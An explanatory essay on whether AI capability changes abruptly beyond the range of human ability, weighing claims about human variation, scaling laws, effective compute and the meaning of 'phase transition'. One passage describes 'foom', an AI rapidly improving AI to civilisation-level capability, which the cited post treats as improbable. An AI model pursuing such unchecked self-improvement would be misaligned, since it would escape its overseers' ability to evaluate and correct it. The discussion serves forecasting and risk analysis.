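# Is there a phase transition in capability beyond the range of human ability?

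## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

People's scores on most mental tests follow a bell curve, with many people near the average and few far from it. AI systems differ by much larger factors in the computing power used to build them. Developers can use ten, a hundred or a million times as much for one system as for another, and the systems built with more have generally been more capable. Some writers on AI conclude that human ability spans a narrow range, which machines will pass through and exceed, perhaps with an abrupt change in what they can do. They call such a change a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water freezing.

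The answer affects how much warning there would be between AI that matches people and AI that far exceeds them. If capability climbs steadily, tests of one system are a fair guide to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that tests during development offer limited assurance about the finished model if a small increase in scale can bring a leap in capability.

### Three claims

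The argument usually conflates three claims. All three refer to the human range, the span of ability on a given task from the least to the most able living people.

- A: people differ little from one another on an absolute scale.
- B: AI systems of much greater scale will have abilities outside the human range.
- C: somewhere beyond that range, capability changes abruptly or in kind.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from a group that studies AI forecasting, discusses the best-known picture of claim A, a diagram by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that puts the "village idiot" almost next to Einstein. People who accept the picture sometimes infer that AI progress around the human level will seem very fast. AI Impacts rejects the picture and thinks the human range is wide compared with the space below it. But the page explicitly does not address how far above humans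 ability could reach, so its argument against A, even if sound, does not affect B.

A can be true and B false. Nearly any adult who practises noughts and crosses for an afternoon stops losing, so practised players hardly differ, and no computer of any size can do better than draw with them. Or ask people to call fair coin tosses: everyone gets about half right, and so will the largest AI system. To get from A to B one needs two more premises, that the task leaves room above the best people and that more scale buys more of the ability in question. (B does not need A either. Chess players differ enormously, and chess programs beat all of them.)

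B can be true and C false, because C needs a premise about the shape of the rise in capability that B doesn't supply. A crane lifts far more than any weightlifter, but an engineer who wants to lift a bit more builds a slightly bigger crane, and there is no size at which lifting turns into something else. Calculators have outdone human arithmetic for over a century, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) remark in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, and a chip that runs twice as fast does twice as many sums.

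C also has two parts, a sudden jump and a change in kind, and either can occur without the other. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its final control loop is added. Performance jumps at that point, but the program has not reorganised itself. Conversely, the laws of fluids give a new and much simpler description of a crowd of molecules, and this change of description requires no sudden break. A jump on a graph is therefore poor evidence of a change in kind, and Krakauer and colleagues would want to see a reorganisation inside the system.

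### Units for human differences

A normal distribution, or bell curve, results when many small independent influences add up. Its spread around the average is usually measured in standard deviations (SD). If men's heights in a country are normally distributed with an average of 175 cm and an SD of 7 cm, then about 68 in 100 men are between 168 and 182 cm, about 95 in 100 are between 161 and 189, and all but 3 in 1,000 are between 154 and 196. Further out, people become rare very quickly. If a trait is exactly normal, about one person in a billion is more than 6 SD above the average, or roughly eight people alive today.

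The SD is a unit relative to a group. A man 3 SD above the average in this example is only 12% taller than average, but for a trait whose SD is half its average, 3 SD above means two and a half times the average. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal units, such as seconds or items recalled. IQ tests are meant to measure g, the general factor that summarises why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They do not provide a ratio scale, because their publishers fit the scores to a bell curve by convention. Chess Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, do not provide one either. A gap of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should take about 91% of the available game points, whether the two are rated 1,000 and 1,400 or 2,400 and 2,800, but a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400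 in any useful sense. So a count of SDs cannot settle claim A, which is about an absolute scale.

Another question is which curve describes the distribution of human ability. niplav, commenting on tickybob's forum post *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (2025), describes two models of intelligence. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) In one, influences such as brain volume and the number of synapses per neuron add up, so the others can make up for a weak one, and ability follows a normal distribution. In the other, the influences multiply, so a single very low one is enough to make overall ability low, and ability follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail in which the logarithm of ability is normally distributed. If ten influences each improve on the baseline by 20%, adding them gives 3 times the baseline, while multiplying them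 gives about 6.2 times. A distribution is called heavy-tailed when extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve, and in such a distribution the best people can be very far above the average.

### Units for AI systems

Three OOMs are a factor of 1,000, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. The scale of an AI system means the size of its inputs, which are its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the data it learns from and the computation used to train it. These tend to grow together. A model with 6 times the parameters also needs more data, so making the best use of them takes about 36 times the computation, or roughly 1.5 OOMs, by the rule of thumb that tickybob uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, training computation for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year,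 or 0.7 OOMs. If that continued until 2030, the largest models could have about 3,000 times the training computation of today's.

Developers also find better methods, which reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute accounts for both changes by measuring how much computation developers would have needed to reach the same performance without the better methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives an early estimate: between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and methods became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, or nearly 7 OOMs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that methods have recently become two to six times more efficient each year. Combined with the fivefold annual growth in computation, this means effective compute grows 10- to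 30-fold a year, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs.

Such figures are less precise than they may seem. Effective compute is relative to a chosen measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, so a different measure can give a different number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimated how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls. Its estimates ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median around 10, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function $f(C)$, where the new method with computation $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with computation $C$. If $f$ is 10 for a large run and 2 for a small one, methods improved tenfold only for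 the large run.

Still, these units let us state B in numbers, without C. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, guesses that once AI systems are close to the best people in a profession, each further OOM of effective compute adds about 1.2 SD of human ability, with very wide error bars. Six OOMs would then add 7.2 SD and leave the systems some 6 SD above the best people. That is far outside the human range, but the sixth OOM would add as much as the first. Redwood Research also finds it plausible that returns fall off steeply just past the human range, in which case the curve would flatten rather than steepen.

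Training a language model means adjusting its parameters so that it predicts text better. Loss is the average error of those predictions. If the model gives a probability of 1/4 to the word that actually comes next, the loss on that word is 2 bits; at a probability of 1/2 it is 1 bit. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to scale, and a common form is

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha}$$

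where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is a floor that no increase in size removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to data. Say the floor is 2, a small model has a loss of 3, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in parameters then halves what remains above the floor, and the loss goes from 3 to 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), a preprint, fits this formula to eight models of one family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The curve accounts for 99.94% of the variation in their loss and shows no transition. The preprint nevertheless argues for a transition in how the models' separate capabilities vary together, which the loss would not reveal. Even if that result is wrong, performance on a single task can change sharply while the loss falls smoothly, because loss is an average over a great many predictions. A smooth scaling law therefore neither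 rules out C nor provides evidence for it.

### What a phase transition is

Water cooled from 20°C to 1°C remains much the same liquid, but water kept at −1°C normally turns to ice. Temperature is the control variable here, which the experimenter changes. The order parameter is the measured property that distinguishes the two phases, such as how regularly the molecules line up. The transition point is the temperature at which that property changes, 0°C for water at ordinary pressure.

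In freezing, the order parameter jumps. Some transitions have no jump: when a magnet cools below its critical temperature, its magnetisation grows from zero, continuously but with a sudden bend at the start. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives the standard formula for how a smooth cause can have this effect. The system settles at whatever value $m$ of the order parameter makes

$$S(m) = \frac{r}{2}m^2 + \frac{u}{4}m^4$$

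as small as possible, where $u$ is positive and $r$ depends on the control variable. One can picture a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. As long as $r$ is positive the valley has a single lowest point, at $m = 0$. Once $r$ is negative the middle rises into a hump, and the ball comes to rest to one side of it, at $m = \pm\sqrt{-r/u}$. Set $u = 1$ and lower $r$ in even steps, through 0.04, 0, −0.04 and −0.08. The size of $m$ is then 0, 0, 0.20 and 0.28. Nothing happens, and then a lot happens at once.

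Strictly speaking, such a break exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system, $m$ fluctuates about its resting value, and the fluctuations smooth out the break. They shrink with the square root of the system's size, so a system 100 times larger has fluctuations a tenth as big. A glass of water has around $10^{25}$ molecules, so the smoothing is too small to notice. AI systems are much smaller, so "phase transition" must have a looser meaning when applied to them.

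How loosely to apply the term to AI is a choice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts how researchers adapted the vocabulary by replacing temperature with model scale or training time, and magnetisation with accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "phase transition" for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in a model's internals, without assuming they are discontinuous. That is reasonable for studying how models learn, but it is too broad for claim C, since almost any important improvement would qualify. A more useful meaning is a change in capability that is abrupt relative to both the change in scale that produces it and the trend before and after.

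### What a demonstration needs

Four things, on that meaning:

1. a scale variable, so that it is clear what increased;
2. a capability measured on a scale that does not itself create jumps;
3. a location above the best humans;
4. a change that is sharp relative to the trend on both sides.

Scale is harder to define than temperature. Krakauer and colleagues object that "scale" in AI combines many quantities, including the content of the training text. Capability can also jump because of a change in method rather than scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a sharp improvement in how well models add large numbers that came when people prompted them to work step by step. Such a jump is weak evidence of what a larger model would do.

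A pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. For example, if a pupil's marks over four terms are 46, 49, 52 and 55, and 50 is a pass, her report card changes from fail to pass between the second and third terms, even though her marks rise by three points each term. Tests that score answers only as right or wrong can make an AI system's progress look sudden in the same way. This is one reason Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the abilities of language models have clear phases at all.

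The location of a transition relative to human ability has to be defined for particular tasks. AI Impacts notes that nobody has a general measure of performance that makes sense across all possible minds, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that any single linear quantity chosen to represent general intelligence would be arbitrary. A system may be far better than the best people at one task and worse than most people at another. The test also needs headroom, because if the best people already score 100%, it cannot measure ability beyond theirs.

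Three-digit addition is a well-known example of an emergent ability, one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but it doesn't establish a sharp change beyond human ability. Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. A careful person with a pencil does better than 80%, so the rise happened within the human range. The comparison includes no model between the last two, so the rise may have been spread across the whole thirteenfold increase in size or confined to a small part of it. It also includes no larger model, so the scores don't show a trend beyond 175 billion parameters.

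## The view that human differences are small and AI scale will exceed them

The case for claims A and B usually starts from Yudkowsky's diagram in the essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He draws intelligence as a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The last two are very close together, which is claim A, and the line continues far past Einstein, which leaves room for claim B. In everyday life, he writes, we picture the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right, because we only ever deal with other people.

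### Shared brain design

Yudkowsky puts the two men together because they have the same kind of brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come down to minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks". In the space of possible brain designs the two are almost in the same place, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. (A chimpanzee has all three of those parts too, so the list by itself does not put the chimpanzee far away.)

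Evolution gives a better reason to expect a shared design. Suppose a complex piece of mental machinery needs ten different genes, and half the population carries each of them. Only about one person in 1,000 then has all ten, so the full machinery appears too rarely for natural selection to favor it much. Complex machinery therefore tends to be common to a whole species, while individuals differ by small variations in the parts they share. AI Impacts, a critic of the diagram, agrees that human brains are extremely similar and disputes only what this implies about performance.

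Neuron counts allow a rough check on the diagram's spacing. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons, a chimpanzee's about a third as many, and a mouse's about 75 million. The SD of brain size among people is around 10%. If each SD multiplies the neuron count by 1.1, the average person is some 74 SD above the mouse and 12 SD above the chimpanzee. A person 2 SD below the human average and one 4 SD above it are 6 SD apart. So the mouse is very far from both of them, as in the diagram, but the chimpanzee is only about twice as far from the average person as these two people are from each other. The count therefore supports the diagram much better for mice than for chimpanzees, though brain size is a crude stand-in for design and correlates only weakly with IQ.

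All of this supports A if distance in design is what matters. It isn't evidence for or against B, because two people can have nearly identical brains whether or not anything better is possible.

### Room above Einstein

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, had noticed that some academics seemed to use a scale that places Einstein beyond a "transhuman". Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to what people imagine at the far end of the scale. He had read about Jupiter Brains, which are planet-sized computers, when he was twelve, and Einstein does not look like an extreme case next to one. He admits that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy.

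*My Childhood Role Model* also makes arguments that don't rely on fiction. Evolution shaped human brains for chasing deer and arguing over who gets the meat, and Einstein managed to use such a brain for physics. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration and trillions of synapses firing. Yudkowsky also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 192 a day, or 5,760 a month, which is far more than anyone has.

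These are reasons to think the best people fall far short of the best possible performance, at least at arithmetic and probably at science. B requires that room for improvement, but the essay gives no evidence that greater scale improves these abilities. Even if human brains are badly suited to physics, a tenfold larger AI system might still not be better at it than people are.

### From a narrow range to a fast crossing

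The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He agrees with Yudkowsky that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small, and he lists advantages that machines have over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at around two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Developers can also copy a program, edit it and give it more memory, which no one can do with a brain. Bostrom expects these advantages to be enormous in the end, and he compares AI progress to a train that may run through the human station without slowing down.

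AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives one of the clearest statements of the reasoning behind that image, before rejecting it. The argument is that imperceptible changes in design lead from the least intelligent person to the most intelligent, so the human range must be very narrow, and AI development will probably cross it "in a blink". On this view, there will be no period of years in which AI is employable but limited, or competent but not worth promoting. The crossing will look shockingly sudden to people because they think of the human range as most of the spectrum of intelligence.

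Even if the human range is narrow, how quickly AI crosses it also depends on the rate of progress within it. Suppose the ability of the best AI systems rises at a steady rate for 50 years, and the human range makes up a fiftieth of the total rise. The systems then cross it in one year. If progress instead slows to a tenth of that rate across the human range, perhaps because developers run out of human examples to train on, the crossing takes ten years.

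It does not support C either. A train passing a short platform at constant speed may seem abrupt to the people standing there, but it has not accelerated. In this version of the argument, the apparent jump comes from where the observers are, and a graph of capability against scale could be a straight line.

Some people who hold this view do expect real acceleration, but for another reason. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes "foom", a scenario in which an AI goes from the capability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. The post quotes Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who expects AI that can do science and engineering to "vastly outperform human intelligence immediately (or very quickly)". The post itself treats foom as improbable. Foom would be driven by AI improving AI, a feedback that could operate whether people differ a little or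 a lot. Capability would rise abruptly over time, but not necessarily with scale, since the AI might be finding better methods rather than using more computation.

### The argument from the bell curve

In online discussions, defenders of the diagram have tried to quantify the width of the range of human ability.

1. The many influences on intelligence add up more or less independently, so its distribution is at least close to normal.
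2. Among the eight billion or so people alive, the most intelligent should then be about 6.4 SD above the average.
3. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the SD at 15. Someone 6.4 SD above the average would score $100 + 6.4 \times 15 = 196$, which is about twice the average.
4. Anything much more than twice as intelligent as the average person is therefore outside the human distribution.

By the same conversion, a person 4 SD above the average is 1.6 times as intelligent as the average person, and one 2 SD below is 0.7 times as intelligent. This appeals to people who expect AI to far surpass humans, because a system ten times as intelligent as the average person would be 60 SD above the average, and no human population of realistic size would include anyone that far above it.

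The additive premise in step 1 may be wrong, because some of the influences may multiply. Even if it is right, the "about twice" comes entirely from step 3, which treats IQ as a ratio scale and takes its 15% from a scoring convention. If the SD were half the average instead of 15% of it, the same person would be 4.2 times as intelligent as the average person. The view has firmer support from the psychologist David Wechsler's 1935 finding that on many measures with a true zero, the best person in a thousand does only two or three times as well as the worst.

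Steps 1 to 3 are an argument for A. Step 4 only identifies where the human distribution ends, though it sounds like B. None of the steps is about machines, so judging whether a machine will exceed the human range requires separate evidence about machines.

### Physical limits on brains

Another version of the view is based on biology. *Plenty of room above us*, an essay that uses the same comparison of mouse, idiot and Einstein, describes human ability as "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker created by evolution". Neurons fire slowly and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, but these constraints don't limit how intelligent other minds could be, so there is no reason to expect AI progress to level off at human ability.

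Even if evolution or surgeons could solve the birth-canal problem, a bigger skull might not help people much. More neurons or faster exchange of information would in principle make us smarter, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that several lines of research suggest physical limits would soon block such gains. For example, neurons communicate through chemical exchanges that are partly random. A neuron can reduce this noise by using more molecules per signal, but each molecule uses energy, and halving the noise takes four times as many because it falls only with the square root of their number.

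In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates how close the brain already is to such limits. He treats the basic operation of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as roughly a multiplication at 8-bit precision, which means distinguishing 256 levels. That takes about 100,000 charge carriers, because the random error is then about 1 part in 316 (the square root of 100,000), just small enough to distinguish 256 levels. Each operation then needs about $10^{-15}$ joules. At an estimated $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ operations a second, the minimum for the whole brain is 0.1 to 1 watt, and moving signals along the wiring takes a similar amount again. The brain actually uses about 20 watts, so on the higher estimate it is only about one order of magnitude from the limit.

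Defenders of the narrow range take this as a cap on human differences. All human brains run on about the same power and use the same kind of parts, and if those parts are within an order of magnitude of the best that physics allows, no person's brain can do more than about ten times the work of another's. If Cannell's estimate is right, the cap holds, but only for operations per second. Two people whose brains perform the same number of operations can still differ greatly in how well they use them, as a good and a bad chess program do on the same computer. The estimate also puts no limit on how far a brain can fall below the typical one. So the physical argument supports A for raw processing, but only weakly for ability.

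This argument supports B more strongly. The birth canal doesn't limit the size of a data centre, which can draw as much power as its owners can buy. One that uses 100 megawatts has the power of five million brains. Even if its chips needed 1,000 times as much energy per operation as a brain does, it could perform as many operations as 5,000 brains. Of the arguments for this view, this one shows most directly how machines could exceed people in scale by far larger factors than people differ from each other. It again assumes that scale turns into ability, since 5,000 brains' worth of operations might produce one mind far outside the human range or the equivalent of 5,000 ordinary people.

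Cannell himself concludes that if the brain is already near the practical limits, progress beyond the human level should be slower, because matching the brain uses up most of the available hardware improvement. If the brain were instead 6 OOMs short of those limits, hardware could go on improving a million-fold after AI had matched it, perhaps over two decades at the rate of progress when he wrote. The brain's efficiency, which helps to establish a narrow human range, is therefore also a reason to expect AI to move beyond that range less quickly. Owners of data centres could still buy more chips, and energy does not seem to constrain them nearly as tightly as it constrains a body, but they would be adding scale at a growing cost, without the cheap gains that better hardware would have brought.

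### Why achievements differ so much

Anyone who holds that human differences are small has to explain why a few people achieve so much more than the rest. Most adults have never published a scientific paper, while some scientists publish hundreds. Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated chess player, would beat an ordinary player essentially every time.

People who hold this view attribute much of the difference in human performance to training. A thousand years ago the typical adult could not read, and in most countries the typical adult now can, with much the same brain. Carlsen has also spent far more of his life on chess than ordinary players have. Small differences in aptitude also affect how much people choose to train. A child who learns 20% faster than her classmates may enjoy the subject more, put in three times the hours, and end up learning 3.6 times as much. Feats such as the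 discovery of general relativity don't show that the range of human ability is wide. They are famous because almost nobody could have done them, and that would be true of the hardest human achievements even if the range were narrow.

The other part of the explanation is that factors multiply. The number of papers a scientist publishes might be the product of intelligence, ideas, effort, persistence and writing skill. If the best person on each of these five factors has 2.5 times as much as the worst, someone at the top on all five will publish about 100 times as much as someone at the bottom on all five. Traits that vary within a narrow range can therefore produce heavy-tailed results without anyone having an extraordinary brain.

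This account is plausible, but it defends A only for the underlying traits. People still differ a hundredfold on the task itself, and employers pay for performance on tasks, which is also what AI developers measure. The account also shows that the width of the human range tells us little about how fast an AI system will cross it. If a system started at the human minimum on all five factors and improved by 10% a year on each, its output would grow by 61% a year. It would need a little under ten years to cross the 2.5-fold range of the traits, and the same time to cross the hundredfold range of the results. Its output would then continue to grow at 61% a year beyond the human range, with no jump at the top.

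## The view that the human range is wide

People differ enormously in what they produce, which is how employers and readers judge them. AI Impacts bases the opposing case on these differences, arguing that on tasks people care about, the human range is large compared with the distance from no ability to the level of the least able people.

### From no ability to world-class

On most tasks, the worst human performance is close to the worst possible, since a person in a coma fails at nearly everything. AI Impacts has the impression that abilities range continuously from people who cannot do a task, through those who can do it a little or passably, to the world champion. Even at recognising a cat, some people do only slightly better than they would in a coma.

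The bottom of the range is therefore close to zero, but only because it includes people with severe illnesses and disabilities, so the comparison between mediocre and excellent people matters more. In science, the best researchers in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive, who are also the most numerous. If the best researcher produces ten times as much as a mediocre one, the mediocre researcher's output is much closer to zero than to the best researcher's. AI Impacts also points to running, where the fastest people are twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although they all have nearly the same body design.

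Yudkowsky and AI Impacts can draw different conclusions from the same figures and both be right, because Yudkowsky compares the human range with what might lie above it and AI Impacts compares it with what lies below. The two- or threefold differences that Wechsler found between people seem tiny next to the gap between people and a planet-sized computer. But if the worst person scores 1 and the best scores 3, the human range covers two thirds of the distance from zero to the best person.

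However, a rock, a mouse and a chimpanzee all score zero at chess, so chess results can't show how much of the work of building a chess-playing mind comes before it can make a legal move. AI Impacts is especially interested in that work, which measures of human performance don't capture. It also grants that the large differences in output may come from learning or non-cognitive skills rather than general ability.

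### Tasks that only the best people can do

*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a question posted on an online forum, suggests that on some tasks the median person is closer to a chimpanzee, or even a rock, than to the best people. The examples are inventing general relativity before 1920 and solving the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Most people could not even contribute usefully to either.

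The objection is that this argument is circular, because the top of the human range defines such tasks. In a population where everyone's best jump is between 1.80 and 1.81 metres, almost nobody could clear a bar at 1.809 metres. The few who did would be famous, yet the range would be one centimetre wide.

Defenders of the wide range replied by comparing people on whole fields of work, such as research in pure mathematics, instead of single feats. The least able people cannot do such research, the median person might contribute a little, and the best people contribute far more. The forum question lists other fields where its author sees the same pattern, including programming, fiction, music and the computer game StarCraft.

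This reply works better for some fields than for others. A program or a novel has some value even if someone else has written a better one. But a research contribution has to go beyond what others already know, so someone who is not quite able to do that may contribute nothing. Part of the circularity therefore remains.

*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* also claims that the gap in chess ability between Carlsen and the median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a "dumb human". Beginners have Elo ratings of around 800, and the world champion around 2,800. If the "dumb human" is rated 800, a ratio of 10 puts the median person at about 980, which is plausible because most people hardly play. A ratio of 1,000 puts the median person at 802, effectively no gap. Elo is not a ratio scale, and other units would give other answers, but the upper figure looks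 more like a figure of speech than an estimate.

### How harmful mutations keep people different

The previous section used evolution to explain why people share the same complex mental machinery. AI Impacts also uses evolution to explain why that machinery should work better in some people than in others.

Each person is born with around 70 new mutations, according to *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary explanations. Far more of them are harmful or neutral than helpful. Since about half of human genes code for the nervous system, many of these mutations affect the brain. Natural selection removes the harmful ones because their carriers raise fewer children on average, but it works slowly when each mutation does little harm, and every generation adds more.

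A simple calculation shows where this ends up. Suppose each person acquires $U$ new harmful mutations that affect the brain, and each mutation reduces the number of children its carriers raise by a fraction $s$. If people carry $n$ of them on average, selection removes about $sn$ per person in each generation while mutation adds $U$. The average stops changing when these are equal:

$$n = \frac{U}{s}$$

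If each person is born with one new mutation, and each mutation reduces its carrier's number of children by 1%, people carry 100 mutations on average. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (SD) of about 10. Someone 3 SD below the average carries 70, and someone 3 SD above it carries 130. If each mutation lowers ability by 1%, the person with 70 is about 1.8 times as able as the person with 130.

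The variation in this calculation does not depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

However, the calculation doesn't show that the variation is wide. If each mutation lowered ability by 5% and selection removed it five times as fast, people would carry about 20 such mutations, and the same comparison would give a factor of about 4. Either figure is compatible with Wechsler's finding, so someone who thinks the range is narrow could accept the whole mutation argument.

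Genetic data support one part of this view, the link between damaging mutations and lower ability. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, studied 76,783 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. People with rare damaging variants in genes that tolerate damage poorly tended to have lower g. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* reports that the more strongly selection acts against the loss of a gene, the more that loss lowers fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An earlier study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no association between ability and the total number of rare variants that change a protein. Many such variants probably do no harm, which may explain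 the difference. None of these results shows how much of the ordinary variation between people comes from harmful mutations.

*Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* describes a rival explanation, balancing selection, in which several versions of a gene persist because none is best in all circumstances. For instance, a version that raises intelligence might harm health. This explanation would weaken AI Impacts' argument, because an engineer who did not have to worry about a body's health could choose the version that raises intelligence every time.

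### Broken machines and new designs

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2015, applied the mutation argument to the claim that AI will cross the human range almost instantly. She mainly argued that the most intelligent people may be "better instantiations of the same design" rather than better designs.

She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A car that crawls because of a broken fuel tank takes only an afternoon to fix, since nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done. An amateur building her own car might conclude that once it reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be fast too, but it contains hardly any of that design work, even if it moves at the same speed as the broken rocket car.

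A dead person's brain can also closely resemble a living one, and AI passed the level of a dead human long ago. If similar brains meant that engineers needed little work to get a machine from one level of ability to the other, AI should have passed living humans almost immediately afterward. It didn't, so the similarity of two brains is not a reliable measure of that work.

A commenter on the post objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, so they differ from living ones in the way that matters most. Grace agreed, and replied that intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that their structure doesn't show. Her reply seems right, so the diagram's defenders need a measure of similarity that tracks engineering difficulty, rather than a list of shared brain parts.

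The same commenter suggested that computers might quickly become better implementations of their own design. Grace replied that this would be strange in a field with so much effort behind it, because it would mean developers had a good design but only broken copies of it. Language models are at least a partial counterexample. Prompting them to work step by step sharply improved their addition of large numbers, so they already had an ability that people had not been getting them to use.

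Grace allows that human variation would be informative about engineering if the harm done by a typical mutation closely matched the difficulty of designing a small improvement. But there seems to be little reason to expect this, since breaking a random part of a machine is usually much easier than improving it.

If human variation is weak evidence about engineering difficulty, then a wide human range supports slow progress no better than a narrow one supports fast progress. AI Impacts accepts this and says that we can learn almost nothing about the likely pace of AI from human variation alone. Its case for a slow crossing has to rely on other evidence, mainly that machines took decades to get from amateur to champion level in several board games. It adds that human variation would be more informative if people turned out to become much more intelligent by spending more energy on thinking,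 because that would suggest that scaling up a mind produces large gains.

### How far people are above other animals

Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, tried to reconcile the two views. He had found Yudkowsky's diagram very convincing, but also Grace's record of gradual progress in games. He accepts that mutations cause variation among people, but thinks this doesn't solve the main puzzle of why machines spend so long in the gap between an average person and Einstein, when the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater.

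People may do some tasks with mental hardware built for other tasks. The brain performs complicated calculations to catch a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose expensive gaming computer runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. To get a calculator, she has to build an extremely slow one out of blocks. Poor chess players may be using their brains in a roundabout way like this, while masters have found a more direct one. That would make the human range in chess wide even if brains hardly differed. Alexander offers driving as a counterexample, because it uses vision and movement, which brains are built for. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers, so the range appeared wide there as well.

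Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but may handle ice badly, and its average performance falls within the human range. Alexander thinks this is true, but is surprised that the average lands in that range so often.

His remaining explanation is that the diagram is wrong, and that people are so far above other animals that even the variation among people is enormous. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far more intelligent than a chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. If developers reach chimpanzee level in five years and continue at the same pace, they will need another 45 years to reach Einstein's level, including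 about 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

The scores are invented, so Alexander looks for real measurements. In a sample of 46 European-American men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' brains range from 275 to 500. He concludes that the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. In the raw figures the first difference is smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against 550 to 775, though he allows for chimpanzees' somewhat smaller bodies. He also argues that volume understates the variation in intelligence, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. But brain size is only weakly related to IQ, so the men with the largest and smallest brains were probably not the most and least intelligent.

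The encephalization quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (a factor of 5 against a factor of 3) but smaller as a difference (2 units against 5). Alexander does not know which comparison is right, and whether the data favour his explanation depends on it.

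Alexander offers whales as a precedent. Most of the variation in size among all animals is among whales, because whales evolved in a niche where greater size was useful and had a body plan that could keep growing. Humans, he suggests, may be to intelligence what whales are to size. He admits that his main objection to the idea is the feeling that it "can't possibly be true, can it?"

If the human range is wide, he warns, evolution must have raised intelligence enormously in a short time, so intelligence must be easy to scale up once a certain level of general ability exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. AI progressing at a steady pace would then take a long time to cross the human range, but adding scale could carry it far beyond that range. His warning depends on evolution having mostly added more of the same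 brain tissue. If language and accumulated culture account for much of the human advantage over chimpanzees, scaling up alone would achieve less.

Ben Pace (2019), in *Why so much variance in human intelligence*, suggests how small differences between brains could produce large differences in what people can do. Culture develops much faster than brains evolve, so a species will build an advanced civilisation soon after it becomes barely able to, and many of that civilisation's tasks will be at the edge of its members' abilities. A small difference between brains could then determine whether someone learns calculus and can help build a rocket. One reply to Pace is that less able humans might have built the same technology, perhaps many times more slowly, in which case there is no sharp threshold at which a species becomes able to build an advanced civilisation.

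### Learning and performing

Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing learning ability with competence. Competence is how well someone performs a task now, which depends heavily on practice. It is therefore fairer to compare Magnus Carlsen with someone who has practised chess as much as he has. The gap between them will then be much smaller, though perhaps still large.

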